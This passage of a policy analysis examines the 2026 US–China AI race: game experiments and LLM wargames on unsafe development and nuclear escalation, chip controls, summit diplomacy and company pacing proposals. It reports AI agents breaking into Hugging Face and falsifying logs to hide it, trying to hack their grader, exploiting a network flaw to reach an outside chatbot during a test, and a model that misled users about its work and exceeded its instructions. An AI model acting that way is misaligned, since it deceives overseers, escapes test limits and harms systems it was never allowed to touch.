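Laboratory games are simpler, but researchers can count the decisions players make. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but players never knew which round would be the last.

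The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The rules imply these average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round:

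| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, the game resembles the stag hunt described earlier, so two players who trusted each other could do much better by holding back.

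Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The data supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made before the experiment: that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the strongest was how players reacted to their rival's last move. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next nearly doubled if the rival had just played Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

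The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but this link was barely significant in the full analysis and disappeared when the researchers left out players' first moves. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

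Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't vary the pressure, since every pair competed under the same rules. The setback hurt only the winner, whereas losing control of a powerful AI system could hurt everyone. Participants had no domestic audience, so they had only their own earnings to consider.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and added versions with three to five players. They first tested whether the models understood the game. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoff. Giving them the correct arithmetic or presenting the choices differently could change their later moves, even though the rules were the same.

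The models had no common strategy. Some chose Unsafe at similar rates but reacted differently to their rivals or to falling behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. This game had no domestic audience either. The results are a reason for caution about using models to simulate leaders, because a model can make a plausible choice without understanding the situation.

### Domestic support in The Prompt War

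Researchers use language models anyway because they are cheap to question thousands of times and were trained on a vast amount of human writing, including writing about war. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) used them to measure the effect of domestic support directly. He told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that it led a nuclear-armed power and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing it was to order an invasion.

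Chupilkin used five scenarios, ranging from a preventive war to the defence of a partner. Each scenario included seven facts, and each fact had two possible values. Domestic support for war, for example, was either 65 or 25 percent, and the chance of a quick victory was either at least 70 percent or at most 30 percent. The other facts were military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage, international condemnation and whether the opportunity would soon pass. Chupilkin ran each of the 640 resulting versions 100 times.

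The average score was 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a good chance of victory by 23. Each of the four costs lowered it by 6 to 9 points, and a closing window of opportunity made almost no difference. Support and the chance of victory also reinforced each other, as the average scores implied by Chupilkin's results show:

| | Victory unlikely | Victory likely |
|---|---|---|
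| 25% of the public supports war | 15 | 29 |
| 65% of the public supports war | 32 | 63 |

A popular war that the country would probably not win scored about the same as an unpopular war that it would probably win. The average score passed 50 only when the war was both popular and winnable, so a hawkish public was not usually enough by itself.

The model remained sensitive to costs when public support was high. Heavy military losses lowered the score by 10 points when support was high and by 5 when it was low. Chupilkin contrasts this with the common view that human leaders worry less about casualties when the public supports them. He also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that low support had already brought the score close to the bottom of the scale, leaving it less room to fall.

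Chupilkin repeated one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence, with four other models. High domestic support added 19 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6 for Claude 3 Haiku and 1 for GPT-4o, compared with 26 for GPT-4o-mini. Only the direction of the effect is consistent, though Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent. GPT-4o averaged 2 out of 100 and almost never favoured war, so domestic support could hardly change its answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less willing to invade when victory was more likely, which suggests that it handled the scenario badly.

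Of these studies, only this one measures the effect of domestic support, but it is weak evidence about an AI race. The models saw domestic support as a percentage in a short list, and no legislators or party rivals argued with them. The question was about starting a war, so the results could equally mean that a reluctant public restrains a leader. All five models are also old, and no well-known study seems to have repeated the test on newer ones.

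### Older and newer models in a crisis

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested whether five language models would escalate conflicts. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models could choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and had no domestic audience to satisfy. All five tended to escalate and build up arms, sometimes suddenly. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple changes to an earlier wargame greatly reduced escalation.

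Newer models also escalated in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

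Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It was usually restrained without one and lost all four of its games against other models, but it won six of eight games with one. In a typical game without a deadline, its most extreme action was to move nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it went as far as threatening cities. A leader who expects the next AI system to decide the race might feel similar pressure to act before time runs out.

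Payne's games could not isolate the effect of time because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. In one of them, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The scoring also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more forceful action gained territory. The lack of concessions may therefore be due to the rules as much as to the models.

Domestic politics appears only in the background of Payne's games. One leader worries about looking weak after early failures, and the other has staked his reputation on challenging the established order. These descriptions never changed, so the games can't show how much they mattered.

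Models may also be poor at imitating different kinds of leader. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis, but did not test the effect of domestic pressure. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers hardly changed when the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Such models would be little use for testing whether hawkish leaders can hold back more easily than dovish ones.

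*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studied models in a repeated security dilemma, again without a domestic audience. The models used public messages to signal their intentions and create informal rules.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice instead of running a game. They gave 151 nuclear policy scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

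That looks far more restrained than how models behaved in Payne's games. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's. Those games lasted many turns and rewarded escalation, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation. The answers they got were also inconsistent. When they asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time.

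Jensen and colleagues also asked AI models whether a country should cooperate with arms control. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, rejected cooperation in 72 percent of its answers, Gemini in 69 percent, and GPT-5.2 in 44 percent. Every arms control question included the opinion of a local official, who represented a small part of the domestic audience. The researchers could not measure the effect of that opinion because they had no questions without it for comparison.

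The high refusal rates may partly reflect the lack of a middle option. In a small follow-up, models could reject both choices and suggest something else. They did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

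## How the US and Chinese governments have behaved

Unlike the leaders in most of these simulations, real leaders have domestic audiences to please. This can lead them to sound tougher or friendlier than they intend to be, so what they said about AI has to be considered separately from what they did.

### Chip controls and the nuclear statement, 2022 to 2025

The United States has acted against China in the AI race mainly by restricting its access to chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking technology to China. A year later it tightened the rules to stop Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling versions that fell just below the limits. In January 2025 it extended the licence requirement worldwide, as HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* recounts. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce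 the worldwide rule, but it took 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy the chips without a licence and rent computing power to Chinese developers.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed on one limit in November 2024, declaring that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* mentions the declaration in its coverage of the 2026 talks. The declaration did not provide for inspections and probably required neither side to give anything up, since neither was known to be planning to let AI launch its missiles.

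Donald Trump's policy in 2025 was to win the AI race, a goal stated in the title of his AI Action Plan. He also escalated a trade war with China, which responded by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The two sides reached a truce that October. Hawks in Congress then lost two fights over chips. Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have the Gain AI Act dropped from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Weeks later the administration let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best at the time, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Most Republicans kept quiet, according to a Business Times commentary, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

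From December 2025 to May 2026, the Trump administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. China probably received far fewer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said Chinese buyers had ordered few Nvidia H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. Still, the approvals show that the hawks could not yet stop Trump from loosening the export controls.

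### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The main reported results of Trump's visit to Beijing in May concerned trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a Board of Trade set up after the summit, and the two governments worked out a plan to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. In September the Chinese government spoke of continuing an AI dialogue, so they may also have discussed AI in May, but they announced nothing specific about it until September.

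Lawmakers in Congress pushed for tougher measures. By July they had moved to add three bills on chip exports to the next defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That week Xi called for shared rules and technical standards for AI at a conference in Shanghai. Neither the bills nor the speech visibly affected the two presidents' plans to meet again.

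### Two governments reject a slowdown

On 12 September, less than two weeks before that meeting, Amodei called for a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they build but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

The Chinese government also reacted on 14 September, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Global Times. State and nationalist media went further and described the proposal as part of an American effort to hold back Chinese AI. One column called it a "quiet cold war". The Insider, a Russian news outlet summarising *Washington Post* reporting, also cites an article by China's minister of state security, who accused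 some countries of using national security as an excuse to restrict access to technology. The quoted passage is about chip controls and does not mention a slowdown.

The Chinese suspicion had some basis. Amodei had called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation along with the slowdown, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that China was supposed to slow down more than the United States. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in Global Times, predicted that no company would really slow down and said that each wanted the others to. But Amodei had also urged Washington to seek international limits with Beijing, and the critics said little about this.

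It is hard to tell whether nationalist media pressured Chinese leaders or repeated the leaders' own views. The ministry and the newspapers took much the same line within days, which suggests they didn't disagree. The criticism didn't stop Beijing from agreeing to AI talks less than two weeks later. It also didn't force Beijing to turn down an American offer, because the proposal came from a company and the American president had already rejected it.

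### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI talks left out chip export controls. Three days later Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Xi. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the wider debate over chip export controls at the time. The summit and the AI talks went ahead despite this debate and Anthropic's unresolved accusation that Chinese companies had copied its models.

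By the time Xi left Washington on 26 September, the two governments had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a US–China dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The leaders also extended the trade truce by two months and agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

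Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he didn't want to share technology because the country was ahead by at least a year, perhaps two (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). That lead is well above ChinaTalk's estimate. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". That undersells the dialogue, but the meeting did not produce any limits on AI.

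The incident channel could still be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test. Chinese officials might think it was a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick way to tell them it wasn't. Such accidents have already happened elsewhere. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal.

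Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the alerts. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

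The rival government also has to believe the warning. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the rival would want evidence, and the evidence might reveal how the model works. This is a smaller version of the inspection problem Coe and Vaynman described.

### The Nvidia scandal

In early November the *New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Alice Huang had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusation a smear. CBS News' *GOP lawmakers negotiating for Jensen Huang to appear before Congress* reports that three Republican House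 committee chairmen demanded a briefing and that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November.

The scandal also exposed a dispute inside the administration. Bessent complained that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the government had not put it on a trade blacklist. Trump suggested on 16 November that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said, as quoted in Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

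Trump was leaving the same day for a trip that included a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. When asked that day about these divisions, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". But his administration also chose that day to issue the chip rule that Beijing had most reason to dislike.

The US rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that would give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the government saw a high risk of smuggling. The rule exempts American companies that report on their use of the chips, as well as systems that recommend products or posts to users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).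 Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Domestic pressure very probably affected this decision. Commerce had promised a replacement for the Biden-era rule since early 2025 but released none until four days after Huang resigned. The Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule themselves and directed Commerce to release it. The House had already passed a bill against the same practice of renting chips remotely. But the Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) points out that Trump often takes tough action on technology before meeting Xi, so he may also have wanted something to bargain with. Officials can hardly have written such a technical rule from scratch in four days, so the scandal more likely determined its timing than its content.

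### Conflicting accounts of Shenzhen

On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule. Guo called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' common understanding. The next day Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport. It was the first time since taking power in 2012 that Xi had personally welcomed a foreign leader at an airport.

Quek and Johnston's experiment suggested that Chinese citizens dislike concessions made under American threats. Xi did not need to make one in Shenzhen, and he could show warmth while his ministries expressed anger. James Chen, a scholar of international relations in Taiwan, expected Beijing to keep a low profile unless it had to respond. Chim Lee, another analyst, said Beijing still saw Trump as a check on harder-line Americans, which would be a good reason not to embarrass him. Both spoke in interviews collected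 in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

The two governments described the meeting of 19 November differently. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It does not mention chips or a specific agreement on AI, but it says the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, a commitment that does not appear in the Chinese account.

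The two versions are compatible, because "human control" could cover military decisions. But a promise that only one side mentions is weak evidence of an agreement. Even Bessent's version leaves open whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. If the promise is real, it extends the 2024 statement beyond nuclear weapons.

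Bessent had claimed more for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, saying that Shenzhen would advance it and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would be a more serious step than agreeing on general principles, because officials on each side would have to reveal something about how they evaluate AI. The Chinese account of Shenzhen describes no safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, and Trump used the wider summit there to oppose global rules that might stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

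Trump also told Fox News that week that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### Congress takes over chip policy

Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value after Huang's departure. Trump spoke to the board, and Vice President JD Vance also intervened. On 23 November the board reinstated Huang before finishing its own investigation. "I convinced them," Trump told CNBC. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed the same day, which the hawks had long wanted, but it didn't satisfy them. Freedom Bunker's *Jensen's Back, And Congress Is Coming For Him* (2026) quotes Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying the matter was "not resolved because Jensen Huang has his job back".

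House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for almost 12 hours on 1 December. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules. He argued against strict export controls but accepted that there must be some boundaries (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

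Shortly before that hearing the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to put three bills into the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do:

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
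| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, and extends American controls to foreign companies after a period of negotiation |

Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century. The White House could still lobby for changes, as it did in 2025, but it would face more resistance this time. Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator, predicted there would be enough votes to override a veto. Trump also wants the higher military spending and Iran war funding that the bill could include. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, therefore thinks Trump will have to sign it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

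If the bills pass, Trump will lose some of his power to show restraint toward China. An 18-month ban would still allow the later Blackwell sales he mentioned to Fox News once it expired. He has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips for now, so the ban would mostly turn his current policy into law. Its main effect would be to stop him from trading those chips away in a negotiation with Xi.

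The concession to hawks resembles those that earlier presidents made to win Senate votes for arms treaties. But those presidents got approval for an agreement in return, and Congress is offering Trump nothing for his AI dialogue. Beijing also objects strongly to chip controls, whereas Moscow seems to have tolerated the earlier concessions.

Republican presidents could once count on Democratic votes for arms treaties, but Democrats now plan to portray Trump as soft on China, and prominent Republicans are openly breaking with him over the issue, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*. Democrats will control Congress from January, which gives Republican leaders another reason to write chip limits on their own terms now.

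Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, as AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports. On 4 December Trump said only that China would be represented in some way, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

### Three readings of Trump's conduct

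Trump may be using a hawk's freedom to talk to China. His trade war had given him a reputation for toughness, and hardly anyone in Congress seems to have attacked the AI dialogue he then opened, since the senators' anger is about chips. This is roughly what the theory of the hawk's advantage predicts, but there are simpler explanations. A dialogue that limits nothing gives hawks little to oppose, and Biden obtained the nuclear statement without Trump's reputation. Kyle Chan, another Brookings researcher, attributes Trump's freedom to Trump's belief that the United States is ahead, which fits the Arctic experiment's results on relative strength. The revolt over chips also suggests that a reputation for toughness can wear out.

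The second reading, that there has been talk but no restraint, fits AI development itself very well. Both governments rejected the slowdown, Trump promised to keep the lead, and neither has announced any limit on training or releasing models. Bessent said after Shenzhen that military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage. An incident channel can still reduce the risk of war without slowing AI development in either country. But this reading can't explain why the administration approved so many chip sales or delayed action against Megaspeed.

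The third reading is that Trump has held back only to protect trade. He approved chip sales for a share of the revenue, seemed to sympathise with an official who may have delayed controls to keep relations calm, and intervened for Huang after markets fell. China's power to cut off rare earths gave him another reason for caution. A delay in arms shipments to Taiwan is the hardest fact to explain by trade alone. Critics also see it as an attempt to please Beijing, so he may be protecting the whole relationship with Xi. In either case, some restraint on AI is a by-product and could disappear if the relationship soured.

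The second and third readings together explain the evidence best so far. The first remains mostly untested, because Trump has not asked his supporters to accept any limit on American AI. A few events could help to separate the three:

| Event | Hawk using his freedom | Talk without restraint | Restraint on trade alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade truce collapses | AI talks continue and move towards limits | AI talks continue without limits | AI talks stall and chip policy hardens |
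| Congress passes the chip bills | Trump enforces them and still seeks an AI agreement | Trump enforces them and keeps talking | Trump looks for exceptions that protect trade |
| China offers a limit on training that inspectors can check | Trump accepts, and most Republicans follow him | Trump refuses | Trump accepts only in return for trade concessions |

The last event would be the most informative, because it would force Trump to choose between keeping his lead and reaching an agreement. A Chinese offer would also test Beijing, which has so far called for human control without having to give anything up. If Beijing made the offer privately, as Kurizaki's model implies it should, Trump could consider it without first having to defend it to Congress, but if he refused, outsiders might not find out for years.

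## How AI companies have behaved

Neither government has accepted a limit on AI development, but several companies have slowed down or held something back. Unlike a president, they answer to investors, customers, their own staff, and the governments that regulate them or buy from them.

### Amodei's proposal for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He argued that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

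Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he argues that a slowdown could greatly reduce the danger if it gave them even a year or two more for that work.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Infobae's *Cuando la IA corre más rápido que el derecho* (2026) describes this as a desk, a badge, a company computer and permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, both during and after training, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did.

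Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for that agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei also wants tighter restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

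Employees had raised the subject before he did. In late July more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for the means to slow down later without asking for a slowdown now.

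### What the other companies promised

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, endorsed the proposal but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies before any release.

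Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. In July he had proposed an American standards body, funded largely by industry and modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. Companies would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. If the body found major risks, the companies could coordinate a slowdown.

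Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry slowdown. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he argued companies already have good reasons to be careful, because customers don't want agents that ignore instructions and courts can hold a company liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. He supported independent evaluators and said Meta had committed most of its computing power to products rather than to recursive self-improvement.

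Zuckerberg's argument works best for harms that customers notice and can sue over. It is weaker for a catastrophe that affects everyone, because a careful company bears the whole cost of its caution and gets only part of the benefit. A company that caused such a catastrophe might also be unable to pay for the damage.

Two companies have begun the first step. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

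In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks both companies have given evaluators less than employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect. An honest company, like an honest state, can have good reasons to keep inspectors out. The evaluators can still report on unreleased models, where Fudenberg and Koh said rivals most need to see progress. But the companies have not announced a joint limit on speed that anyone could monitor.

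### Cancelled releases and paused training

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to give up on difficult work. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it went beyond its instructions without asking, even when using outside tools could be risky, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard.

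Cancelling an upgrade the day before its annual developer conference was embarrassing for OpenAI but not ruinous. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and that it said others would follow soon. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base. By mid-November the research group Epoch AI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI probably lost weeks rather than its place in the race.

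Much of the outside pressure favoured caution. Florida's attorney general, who was already suing OpenAI, had asked a court for an injunction, and his demands included a ban on new models without additional safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI was also about to apologise to Australia, where its models had gained unauthorised access to four government websites, and a Senate subcommittee was preparing a hearing on rogue agents. Also, few customers want an agent that lies about its work. The case supports Zuckerberg's view that a company will hold back a bad product without any agreement, but it is little evidence of whether a company would hold back a dangerous product that customers liked.

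Pausing training may set a company back further, because it delays every model built on the result. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Nolan reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI had already disclosed a pause. In late September, OpenAI again suspended training of its most powerful models, because one of them had exploited a flaw in its network settings to consult an outside chatbot during a test. The company said it would resume once it was confident it had fixed the problem.

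These were repairs after accidents, and each company could end them when it judged the repair complete. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is closer to pacing, since Amodei presented it as a way to improve the next model's security and alignment before training began. If Anthropic lost all six weeks, that would be about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead over Chinese developers. Anthropic's American rivals are closer behind it than the Chinese developers are. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by a single company would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that was needed. With the November delay, it accepted a small risk of losing ground to its rivals.

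### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

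Withholding these findings was easier than delaying a model. The companies gave up some scientific credit, but no customer was waiting for the methods, and publishing them could have helped criminals. But secrecy may not last long, because if two companies made such discoveries independently, a third could too.

Both companies restricted what they published and who could see it, but did not announce a halt to the research. *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause it and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

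### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government wanted the company to show less restraint. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October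 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The ruling could matter well beyond weapons. Pacing depends on companies being able to restrict or withdraw their models, and a developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to give up that right in advance.

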